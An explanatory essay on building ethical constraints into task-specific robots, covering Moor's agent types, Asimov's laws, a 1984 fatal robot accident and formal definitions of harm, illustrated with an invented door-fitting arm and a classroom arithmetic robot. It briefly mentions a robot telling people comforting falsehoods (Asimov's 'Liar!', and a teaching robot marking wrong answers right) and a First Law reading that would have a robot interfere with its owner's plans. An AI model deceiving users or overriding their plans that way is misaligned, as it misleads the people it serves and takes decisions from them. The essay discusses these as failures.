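# Building ethical constraints into single-purpose robots, from car assembly to the classroom

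## What is a task-specific robot, and in what sense can it be ethical?

A task-specific robot is designed and installed to do one job or a small fixed set of jobs. Examples include the welding arm in a car plant and the disc-shaped robot that vacuums a living room. Engineers can build such a robot to avoid certain plainly wrong acts, above all injuring the people around it. For about twenty years, philosophers have argued about what to call a robot built this way, and whether "ethical" is too strong a word.

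"Robot" has no single agreed meaning either. In the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist George Bekey defines a robot as a machine that "senses, thinks and acts". By his definition a robot must be a physical object, so a program that only runs on a computer does not count. It must also take in information through sensors and process it with its own computing resources. For most of these machines, "decides" is more accurate than "thinks", and deciding may only mean comparing a sensor reading with a number in memory.

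*Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or something like them. The draft of the next edition keeps the definition. A note to the definition counts the control system as part of the robot. On that reading, a speed limit in the control software belongs to the robot, just as its steel parts do.

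A general-purpose robot, by contrast, is meant to take on many jobs, including ones its makers did not list, often from spoken or written instructions. It is hard to tell from a robot's appearance which kind it is. The same model of arm could fit doors for ten years or, with different software, take instructions from whoever is standing next to it.

Calling a robot good means something different when it has one purpose than when it has many. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), an early statement of the field, notes that a good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves clean floors, each judged by the purposes of its designers and users. The paper then asks whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errands, which no job description can settle.

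### Two invented robots

The door-fitting arm stands beside a car assembly line. It has six joints, a reach of about two and a half metres and a gripper with suction cups. It takes a door from a rack, carries it to the car body, holds it against the hinges while a worker drives the bolts and connects the wiring, then lets go and swings back for the next one. A fence with a gate closes off the rack side, but the side facing the line is open so the worker can reach the car.

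Sensors in the joints measure their angles, and another at the wrist measures how hard the door is pressing against anything. A camera finds the hinge holes. A laser scanner near the floor detects anything that comes within a set distance, and a switch on the gate signals whether it is open. The arm can only follow a stored path faster or slower, grip, hold, release, or stop. The people nearby are the worker with the bolts, colleagues at the next stations, a technician who comes through the gate for repairs, and occasionally someone who isn't supposed to be there.

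The arithmetic robot sits on a table in a primary school and drills eight-year-olds in multiplication and division. It is forty centimetres tall, with a touchscreen, a microphone, a camera and motors too weak to pinch a finger. It can show a problem and read it aloud, mark an answer right or wrong, give a hint, offer praise, choose an easier or harder problem, turn its head, and store scores for the teacher. It works with one child at a time while others watch. The teacher is usually busy at the far end of the room, and parents may see the scores without ever seeing the robot.

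Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, points out that a robot working as a teacher or classroom assistant could have to decide which of the children's behaviour is acceptable and which is punishable. The arithmetic robot's job does not include discipline, and its list of actions contains none for carrying it out.

### Goals and constraints

Each robot has a goal, the outcome it is programmed to bring about. The arm's goal is for the door to hang straight on its hinges before the car moves on, and the arithmetic robot's goal is for a child to get more sums right. A constraint limits what the robot may do, whatever its goal.

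A constraint differs from a heavily weighted goal in that no benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the arm's controller gives each available path one point for each second it saves, and subtracts ten points if the path brings the door within half a metre of a person. A path that saves twelve seconds but passes close to the worker scores two, while a path that saves one second and keeps well clear scores one, so the controller picks the close path. If the engineers write the half-metre rule as a constraint instead, the controller discards the close path before scoring, however much time it would save. In symbols, the weighted version chooses the path *a* that maximises *s*(*a*) − 10*h*(*a*), where *s* is the seconds saved and *h* is 1 for a path that comes too close and 0 otherwise. The constrained version maximises *s*(*a*) among paths with *h*(*a*) = 0.

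In the classroom, too, a program with only a goal would favour reading scores aloud if that made children work harder. A constraint against disclosing one child's score to another rules out reading them aloud, however well it works.

A robot that follows a constraint will sometimes fail to do its job. If the worker stands where every path would bring the robot too close, the car moves on without a door. Whoever writes the constraint has accepted that in advance. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe ethical decisions in a related way, as selecting actions where constraints, principles, values and social norms play a central part in determining which responses are acceptable. Their description covers much more than a half-metre rule, since they have in mind decisions that people make with unclear or false information and conflicting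 values.

### Hazard, risk, safety function, safe state

Safety engineers have their own terms for what constraints are meant to prevent, and four of these terms are enough to understand most of their work on the door-fitting arm.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and it can be present all day without hurting anyone. The moving arm, the door in its gripper, and the closing gap between the door and the car body are all hazards.

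Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A bruised forearm every month deserves an engineer's attention because it happens often, and a crushed chest once in fifty years does because it is so severe. The fence leaves the hazard unchanged, since the arm behind it swings with as much force as before, but it lowers the risk because people are seldom within reach. Slowing the arm on the open side mainly reduces the severity of an injury, though it also gives the worker more time to step back.

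A safety function is a part of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The clearest example on this arm is the circuit that stops it when the gate opens. The suction gripper is also a safety function, because if it loses its hold, a door can fall on somebody's feet. Its grip needs the same care as the gate circuit, even though the gripper is easy to mistake for just a working tool. The camera that finds the hinge holes is probably not a safety function, because its failure would only scratch a door.

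A safe state is a condition the robot can fall back to in which it does no harm. For the arm, this usually means standing still with the brakes on, and the designers must ensure that a loss of power does not also release the door. Standing still is not safe if someone is pinned between the door and the car, but most of the time it is. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state. The arithmetic robot can go quiet and show a message to call the teacher.

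### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The scheme people most often use to decide where the word "ethical" applies to robots comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who published it in 2006 and restated it several times. It is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor counts software as well as hardware as robots, so his definition is broader than Bekey's.

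An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. He also mentions the robot jockeys that race camels in Qatar, reducing the exploitation of children as riders. A machine's impact can turn from good to bad even if the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year, which works properly until 2000 and then misleads people.

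An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine is designed to hand out the right amount, check that the account can cover it and, often, limit daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too near. Moor calls these "designed reflexes". A machine can also be implicitly unethical, such as a home computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

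An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says such an agent acts from ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to ethics. He had no working example. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he called the explicit ethical robot "futuristic at the moment" and took his illustrations from fiction. His most practical example was an imagined robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first.

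A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

Both of the invented robots belong to more than one kind. The arm is an ethical impact agent because it spares somebody's back, and it would still be one if it broke somebody's hand. It is also an implicit ethical agent because of its gate circuit and speed limit. Like the two-digit program, it can fail when conditions change but its software doesn't. A speed that was safe with a light door may be unsafe when the plant changes to a heavier one. The arithmetic robot is an ethical impact agent because it affects what children learn and how they feel afterwards. It becomes an implicit ethical agent once its designers build in limits, such as the one on disclosing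 scores. Neither robot is an explicit ethical agent, because neither has any principles to weigh against each other.

Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be one of degree. Sharkey applied Moor's scheme to two research systems whose builders had described them in ethical terms, and suggested that both might be implicit agents, like the cash machine. People disagree about whether fixed limits count as ethics at all, and Moor himself thought that to aim only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little".

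### Asimov's three laws

The fictional robots that Moor had in mind as explicit agents are mainly those of Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, observes that when the talk turns to rules for robots, many people's first thought is of Asimov's laws. They date from 1942:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it let one come to harm by doing nothing.
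2. A robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as far as the first two laws permit.

In Asimov's laws, orders supply the robot's goal, and the First Law is a constraint that outranks them. Likewise, in the car plant, the gate switch always overrides the door program. But the laws also depend on abilities that Asimov was free to invent. His fictional robots have "positronic brains" that let them, in any situation, recognise a human being, follow an order in ordinary speech, and foresee the consequences of acting or doing nothing. Even so, the laws cause trouble in his stories, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. As a specification for a real machine, the First Law fails much sooner, because it requires the robot to recognise harm, and Sharkey asks how a robot could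 even do that.

The door-fitting arm cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley full of bolts. Its scanner signals only that something is 1.2 metres away, so the arm stops for both.

### Operational and functional morality

Moor sorts machines by what their designers have put inside them. Wallach and Allen, in their book *Moral Machines*, use two dimensions. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without a person directing it, and sensitivity is how far it can register ethically relevant facts. The magazine Yale Scientific, in an article on Wallach's work, illustrates both with household objects. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive only to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace.

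A machine that is low on both scales has only *operational morality*. Its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed its response to each, so the moral significance of what it does lies wholly with the people who design and use it. *Functional morality* begins when designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. Wallach argues in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that the machine itself will then have to process moral considerations in choosing what to do.

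Robots in homes, as well as those in factories, can fall on the operational side of the line. Yale Scientific's example is a robot that looks after elderly people. A patient may refuse to take a medicine, which raises an ethical problem, but the designers can foresee this and decide beforehand how the robot will respond.

The door-fitting arm is operationally moral. If it injures the worker, the people to question are those who set the speed, placed the scanner or decided that this side needed no fence. Even here, complete foresight is an idealisation. Allen and colleagues note that different teams and companies make the parts of a modern machine, so no single person may fully grasp how the whole will respond to new inputs. The arm could come from one firm, the gripper from another and the scanner from a third, with the plant's own engineers writing the program that joins them. Wallach allows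 for this by calling a machine operationally moral only "to the extent that" its designers can predict what it will meet.

The arithmetic robot is harder to classify. Its designers can list every problem it will set and every answer it will accept, but not everything an eight-year-old might say to it between problems, such as a joke or something about home that an adult ought to hear. As long as the robot speaks only from a fixed set of sentences, its designers have at least read everything it can say, and it stays on the operational side of Wallach's line. A version that composed its own replies to the child would cross that line, even if arithmetic were still its only job.

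## Why should a narrow job make ethical constraints easier to build in?

In *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 Scientific American article, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson concede that nobody has yet produced a set of ethical principles that everyone accepts. But they argue that machines usually work in "specific, limited domains", and that deciding how a machine should behave in one of those is "a less daunting task" than writing universal rules of right and wrong.

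Moor similarly argued that computers in general work best in well-defined domains and not very well in open, unpredictable ones. He thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that computers lack common sense, which ethics depends on heavily. But a robot without common sense might do "well enough" in a limited set of situations. The door-fitting arm does not need the common sense to expect people to bend down for dropped bolts if the engineer who positioned the scanner took that into account.

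Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

- Designers can list in advance the situations the robot will meet.
- The robot's body and commands limit the harm it can do.
- People who disagree about ethical theory agree about most cases that come up within one job.
- The robot has a safe state to fall back to when something goes wrong.
- Engineers can test the result before anyone has to rely on it.

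If all five are true of a robot, its designers can do the ethical thinking beforehand and give the robot only a set of limits to obey.

### Listing the situations

We can estimate the length of the arm's list using invented numbers. Suppose the engineers divide the floor around the arm into six zones and note which one the nearest person is in, with the outermost zone meaning that nobody is close. The arm has three speeds (stopped, slow and full) and five actions (reaching for a door, carrying it, holding it against the hinges, letting go, and swinging back empty). The gate is either open or shut. That makes 6 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 180 cases. At two minutes per case, an engineer could decide which ones are acceptable in six hours.

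If we describe a situation with *k* features that can take *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ values, there are *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ cases. Anything the plant adds to the arm's work therefore multiplies the total.

| Change to the installation | Multiplies the count by | Cases | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm as described | – | 180 | 6 hours |
| It fits bonnets and boot lids as well as doors | 3 | 540 | 18 hours |
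| It can pick up four tools instead of one | 4 | 2,160 | 72 hours |
| The engineers distinguish line workers, technicians and visitors | 3 | 6,480 | 216 hours |

Adding ten more yes-or-no facts, such as whether the floor is wet, would multiply the last figure by 1,024, and the work would take the engineer more than a century of working weeks. For a robot that takes open-ended instructions, nobody can say how many jobs to put in the first row.

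One constraint can settle many cases at once, so the work is easier than the multiplication suggests. A ban on motion while the gate is open rules out 60 of the original 180 cases, and it still holds when the arm changes tools. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out another advantage of constraints: a system that satisfies one is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. Some constraints do depend on the tool, however. Half a metre of clearance may be enough for a door with a padded edge but too little for a drill, so somebody still has to work out which old limits still apply after each addition.

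Nallur also notes that a designer must choose a robot's rules in advance, so the robot will have difficulty with situations the designer did not anticipate. The Andersons themselves call it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to anticipate every decision a robot might face, and want robots that can apply principles to new cases. Their doubt applies much less to a machine with five actions than to one with a wide range of tasks, such as the care-home assistant they imagine fetching drinks, carrying messages and settling who gets the television remote.

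The arithmetic robot's problems and answers are fixed, so the situations it will face look even easier to list than the arm's, but its designers can't list the child's possible conditions as easily. She may give a wrong answer because she can't divide, she is tired, or the boy next to her is laughing. Whether a brisk "Try again" is harmless depends on the reason, and the robot has no sensor that can distinguish these reasons as the scanner distinguishes near from far.

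### What the body and the commands rule out

Designers do not need a rule against something the robot physically cannot do. The assembly arm has no microphone, so it cannot record workers' conversations. The arithmetic robot's motors are too weak to pinch a finger, so its programmers do not need a rule to prevent that.

In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the word to cover building surroundings that suit a machine of limited ability. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box, and its user only has to load the racks. A humanoid robot at a sink would have to recognise a nonstick pan and use a soft brush on it, avoid scrubbing a tablet computer that looks like a plate, and stay out of people's way.

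Floridi used envelopment to explain when robots succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that it should also decide when a machine is acceptable. He says that to build an envelope, people need to know a machine's inputs, outputs, functions and boundaries, as well as any data it was trained on. Strict limits on one of these can sometimes make up for ignorance about another. In his extreme example, a machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers, whose inputs nobody understands, would be acceptable if it fought other robots inside a protected arena.

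The arm can reach two and a half metres. Its body limits the ways it can hurt someone, mainly to striking, crushing and dropping things, but does little to limit how severe the injuries can be. Its designers therefore have only a few kinds of harm to consider, but have to take all of them seriously.

Giving the arithmetic robot weak motors would prevent most physical harms, but not other kinds. Sharkey writes that a robot's actions could also lead to psychological trauma and emotional upset, and Robbins counts invasions of privacy as harms. He recalls a woman who reported in 2018 that her Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled home assistant, had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. Amazon said the device had misheard the conversation as a series of commands. The Echo could make this mistake because it had a microphone, a contact list and a way to send messages.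 A teaching robot with no connection to the outside world could mishear a child just as badly, but it couldn't send the recording to anyone. Designers can firmly limit that harm by leaving out the connection, but there is no part they could leave out to stop praise from embarrassing a child in front of her friends.

### Agreement within one job

According to the Scientific American article, the designers of a robot arm don't have to wait for philosophers to settle the foundations of ethics, because in many of the contexts where robots are likely to work, most ethicists would agree on what is permissible in a particular situation. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, and a Kantian, who holds that one must never treat a person merely as a means, have different reasons for keeping a moving door away from a worker's head, but engineers can write the same half-metre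 rule for both.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, add that people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat humans than on how humans ought to treat one another. Their program derives ethical principles from example cases that ethicists have judged. To test for agreement, they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas from four domains and compared the answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and there was no dilemma on which a majority disagreed with it.

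This is modest support, because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the total. The most contested domain was treatment refusal, where the question is whether a health worker should try again to change the patient's mind. Agreement was clearer on medication reminders, search and rescue, and help with driving, where robot designers would have more use for it.

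In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 systems that researchers had built or described in detail. They take a similar view of everyday cases, observing that dilemmas are rare in many domains and that experts and lay people largely agree on what counts as adequate behaviour. But they warn that agreement does not make an opinion right, since much of the world agreed until a century and a half ago that slavery was acceptable. Likewise, everyone in a plant's planning office might agree that an occasional bruised wrist is worth tolerating for a faster line, but the injured worker might disagree.

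In cases without agreement, the Andersons say machines "should not be allowed to make autonomous decisions at all". This rule is appealing because it keeps a programmer from settling an open moral question for everybody else. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act also has a moral side, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates. People also lose whatever good the machine would have done. The Andersons themselves warn that barring robots from every ethically doubtful action could needlessly rule out useful work.

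The rule is easy to follow for the arm. If people disagree about how hard it may press against a forearm, the engineers can fence off the open side until the disagreement is settled, though some workers will get sore backs as a result. The rule is harder to follow in the classroom. Suppose a child tells the arithmetic robot that she is afraid to go home. People may well disagree about when a machine should repeat what a child has said to it. A robot that makes no decision continues the lesson, and the teacher never hears about it. The designers can have the robot call the teacher whenever a child says something it cannot match to an answer, but they would then be deciding for themselves when it should repeat what a child says.

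### Stopping as a way out

A safe state makes mistakes in the list of situations less dangerous. If the engineers forgot that someone might park a trolley beside the arm, the arm stops anyway and the plant loses a little time. Stopping is good enough for most surprises on the line, but not when the arm is already pressing on somebody.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US agency that researches workplace injuries, investigated such a case in 1984. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a press, in a programmed cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. A 34-year-old operator went inside the safety rail while the robot was running, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel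 post. The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest.

A man at the next station heard the air hose hissing for ten to fifteen minutes before he went to look. Other workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller and gave up. The director of manufacturing finally moved the robot off the operator with a second controller from another robot. The operator died five days later. Doctors found no broken bones or physical sign of crushing, and the medical examiner gave the cause of death as necrosis of the brain, which suggests that the time he spent under pressure did more damage than the force of the blow.

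When a robot stalls, it stops moving but its drive keeps pushing. An emergency stop would have been better because it can cut the drive, but an arm with its brakes locked might still have held the man in place. He needed the arm to move off him quickly. The post also contributed by giving the robot something to pin him against, although the CDC (the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which includes NIOSH) recorded that it was there to restrict unwanted movement of the arm.

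*Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes a second death in the United States, in which colleagues found an operator lying on his back on a conveyor with the working end of a robot pressing on his chest.

So the door-fitting arm needs a more complicated rule than "when in doubt, stop". If it is touching somebody, it should release the pressure, and the force sensor at its wrist could trigger that. But a wrist sensor would have registered nothing in the 1984 accident, because the back of the robot pinned the victim. The designers could also let a bystander release the brakes and push the arm away by hand, but they would have to make sure that this doesn't drop the arm, or the door it is carrying, onto the person underneath. Even a robot that has stopped safely may start again when it receives a signal, and NIOSH wanted every training course to include the warning "If the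 robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

The arithmetic robot cannot trap anybody, so its safe state does not have to account for a pinned operator. But going silent does not switch off the microphone, so the designers have to include that step in the safe state explicitly. The timing also matters, because an eight-year-old whose robot goes blank right after she gets a sum wrong may think that she broke it or that it is cross with her.

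### Testing the result

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a thermostat is easy to judge because everyone can agree on the temperature at which it should turn on the heating. There is no such agreed measure for a machine that is supposed to act morally. Narrowing the job helps because it replaces the vague question of whether the machine acts morally with several definite ones. For the arm, a technician can hold a test object in each zone, open the gate at each stage of the cycle, and measure how far the door travels before it stops. The technician can repeat these tests a thousand times, with a clear pass or fail each time.

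The survey's judgement that a single domain makes the work "more manageable" comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose own system was for military robots. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not compare the behaviour of narrow and general systems, and could hardly have done so with the material they had. Nearly three in four of the systems they surveyed were general proposals tied to no particular domain, and more than half of the publications offered an informal evaluation or none. They call for test sets for each domain, with typical cases and answers that experts in that domain accept. They also note that a process developed for one domain may not transfer to another.

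Engineers can go further than trials and have software examine every state that a mathematical model of the machine can reach, a technique called model checking. This can be slow. Nallur reports that Dennis and colleagues needed four days to verify four properties of an unmanned aircraft. Checking a model of the arm with 180 cases would be much faster. But as Nallur describes it, the technique assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen, so a model of the 1984 robot that left out the man with the air gun could have passed every check.

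Testers can examine some of the arithmetic robot's limits as thoroughly as the arm's. For example, they can log in as each parent and check whether anyone else's scores appear. They have no comparable test for "does not discourage a child", because the effect may take weeks to show and words that discourage one child may encourage another.

### Narrow task, wide situation

The main objection to this argument is that a robot with a narrow task can still face a wide range of situations. It would be hard to find a narrower task than 27 fixed steps between a casting machine and a press. Those steps did not include sweeping the floor, but scrap metal collected there, the air hose was long enough to reach it, and the safety rail had gaps of about 80 and 50 centimetres at its ends. The operator went inside the rail while the robot was running. Less than three weeks earlier, he had finished a training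 course that forbade this, and fellow workers had seen him do it before.

A robot's job can be narrow in four ways. Its *task* is narrow if the goal is fixed and specific. Its *actions* are narrow if it has only a few and their effects are predictable. Its *surroundings* are narrow if little in them changes without the designers' knowledge. The *people affected* are a narrow group if the designers know who they are and how they differ. Robbins draws some of these distinctions when he treats the dish-washing humanoid's unpredictable inputs, shared kitchen and vague instructions as separate problems.

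The door-fitting arm is narrow in all four ways. It hangs doors, it has a handful of actions that engineers can measure, and the car bodies arrive at the same spot on the same floor. The people near it are mostly adults whom the plant has trained and can instruct. This last kind of narrowness is the least secure because it depends on people staying where they are supposed to be, so the plant has to maintain it with fences and supervision.

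The arithmetic robot has the first kind but not much of the others. Its list of actions is short, but the effect of a hint or a word of praise varies with the child who hears it. It works in a classroom, where children wander over, overhear and interrupt. It affects every child in the class, whatever their troubles with numbers or at home, as well as parents the designers will never meet. The number of jobs was only one of the factors in the count for the arm, and holding it at one doesn't reduce the others.

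Driverless cars have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since driving is one task but a public road can contain almost anything. According to Robbins, a proper envelope for them would require signals built into the road and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. He warns that an envelope can itself be unethical, and that people should find out what envelope a machine would need before they let it in. Sharkey found that the robots researchers have called ethical operate only in "quite constrained and limited application domains", which a laboratory can arrange without inconveniencing anyone. A school could do something similar by putting the arithmetic robot in a booth with one child at a time. The booth would keep the other children from overhearing the child's mistakes, but the teacher could no longer see her.

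## What counts as harm, and which harmful acts are obvious?

A customer who orders the door-fitting arm or the arithmetic robot will ask for a machine that does not harm people. A programmer cannot code that request as it stands, because it does not specify what the robot should measure, how far ahead it should look, or how it should respond to what it finds.

### The First Law as a specification

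Asimov's First Law is the best-known attempt to put the request into one sentence, but it assumes that a robot can foresee the consequences of its actions. Sharkey points out that these include how the robot's actions interact with what people do. If the arm slows down near the worker, for instance, he may lean in further to save time. Sharkey adds that the law seems to be about short-term physical safety, although a robot can also cause physical harm indirectly and much later. An arm that holds every door five centimetres too low may damage a worker's back over ten years without any sensor registering it.

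The First Law's clause about inaction requires even more. Moor observes that it might oblige robots to roam the world trying to prevent harm, and that a robot personal assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans because they carry some risk. The arm cannot roam, but the clause would give it a reason to restrain any worker within reach who was leaving to smoke.

Asimov wrote several stories about such failures. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, describes "Liar!", in which a telepathic robot tells people what they want to hear and fails to foresee the greater harm when the truth comes out. The arithmetic robot could make a similar mistake by marking wrong answers right to spare a child's feelings. Kuipers concludes that no simple, fixed set of moral rules can guide robots adequately in a complex society. A robot with one job needs much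 less guidance, but its designers still have to decide what they mean by harm.

### Worse off than what?

On most accounts, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than some baseline. Philosophers disagree about what the baseline should be.

The simplest baseline is how the person was before, which works for a broken wrist. But suppose a fault makes the arithmetic robot set a child the same ten sums all term. She knows as much in December as she did in September, so by this baseline the robot has not harmed her.

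A more popular baseline is how the person would have been without the act. By this baseline, the robot has harmed the child, because she would have learned her seven times table from the teacher. However, it also counts every withheld kindness as a harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. The baseline also fails when something else would have done the same damage. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack leaves him no worse off than he would have been without it. A car plant could use the same reasoning to excuse a robot arm that breaks a worker's hand just before a falling bonnet would have broken it.

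One can also compare the outcome with what the person was owed. Robin had no claim to the golf clubs, but a child at school has a claim to be taught. This comparison gives sensible answers in both cases, but only once people agree on who is owed what. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic ones.

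Beckers and colleagues keep the notion and define it in a way that combines the last two baselines. An act harms a person if both of these are true:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a *default*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard for that situation.
- The act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The act *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, they would really have done at least as well under the alternative.

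Their main example is a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. Bob's outcome scores 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default is 1, because Bob can expect to arrive unhurt, 0.5 falls below it.

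The next step is to check what caused the injury. The method allows us to change the act while holding other facts as they actually were, and in fact Bob never hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and remove the steering, Bob is unhurt. So steering into the fence caused a 0.5 rather than a 1, and the car harmed Bob. (The same step gives the right answer for Batman, since the cannonball did not in fact kill him.)

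If the car had really done nothing, though, Bob would have scored 0. The car therefore did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob disagrees, because he believes he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If we add "alert Bob" to the car's options and assume he is right about his driving, one alternative scores 1, and the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues trace this dispute to the list of options each side has in mind, but they do not try to settle it.

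The same dispute could arise over the robot arm. Suppose it has trapped a worker's forearm against the car body and springs back so fast that the edge of the door cuts him. If the designers gave it only two responses, staying put and springing back, they can say the cut was the lesser injury. The worker can answer that they should have built in a slower retreat.

Researchers also disagree about the default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an act's outcome with that of a default *action*. They find the definition by Beckers and colleagues too permissive, because an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare the two approaches on a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills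 the rest. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the one that never kills.

If the default action is to give no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, those who would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues get 16% and 20%, because they also count patients who died on the first treatment but would have survived on the second. They object that under the no-treatment default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. The objection matters for robots, because standing still is their natural default action. With that default, an arm that stops while pinning someone counts as doing no harm, which is the wrong answer in the case of the die-casting operator who died in 1984.

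*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a problem with comparing options two at a time. In its hypothetical trials of tuberculosis treatments, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm, compared with no treatment. Weak antibiotics also help at least as many as they harm, compared with strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A robot's software could deteriorate in the same way over a series of updates, even if each update left more people better off than worse off.

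They propose scoring every outcome and ranking the options by their average score, which rules out a circular ranking. With their illustrative scores, however, all three options average 3.5, including no treatment, under which one patient in six dies within a year. The ranking is only as good as the scores, so somebody still has to decide how much worse death is than a drug-resistant infection.

### What a specification has to settle

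The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to a person's interests. His list of basic interests includes bodily health, emotional stability, friendships, a minimal income and some freedom from interference. The arm could set back several of these interests. If it stops forty times a shift, for instance, the workers may lose a bonus. Its engineers can reasonably limit their specification to bodily injury, as long as they say so and somebody else at the plant is responsible for pay.

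They also have to decide how slight a contact can be and still count as harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to be a range, so an outcome within it is neither a harm nor a benefit. A light brush against a sleeve could fall within that range, but the same contact can affect two people very differently. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) do not count a robot vacuum cleaner bumping somebody's toe as harm. They contrast this with a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's walking stick, which can lead to a serious injury.

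Most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to prevent an injury, but deleting the First Law's clause about inaction would leave out some failures to act that the specification has to cover. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient. They say the robot causes the infection that follows, even though in one sense it only failed to do something, because removing the sponge was part of a task it had begun. Likewise, an arm that stops gripping can drop a door on somebody's foot. The specification can therefore require the arm to finish safely whatever it has started, without requiring it to catch a worker who trips. Hutler and colleagues call the range of harms that a robot must avoid causing its "sphere of responsibility", which depends on its job and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for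 preventing a fall upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the fall.

Engineers also have to weigh a certain, moderate harm against a small risk of a severe one, and the choice of default can change which option is less harmful. *Quantifying Harm* gives the example of a doctor who can either prescribe a drug that keeps a patient's well-being at 0.5 or operate. Surgery restores the patient's well-being to 1 but has a probability *p* of killing them, which counts as 0. If the default is 1, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery causes an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful whenever *p* is below 0.5. But if the patient has become used to the drug, the default may be 0.5. Then the drug causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the drug is less harmful however small *p* is.

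Beckers and colleagues also note that people tend to treat the risk of a fatal car accident as zero. They offer a way to give such small probabilities less weight, but leave policymakers to judge when that is appropriate. Giving small risks less weight would be a bad idea for a machine that repeats the same movement all day. An arm that fits one door a minute for sixteen hours a day, 250 days a year, completes 240,000 cycles a year. If the chance of a serious injury is one in two million per cycle, the arm will cause one about every eight years on average, and a company with a hundred such arms should expect twelve a year. Whoever sets a limit on risk therefore has to state whether it applies to a cycle, a year or a whole company.

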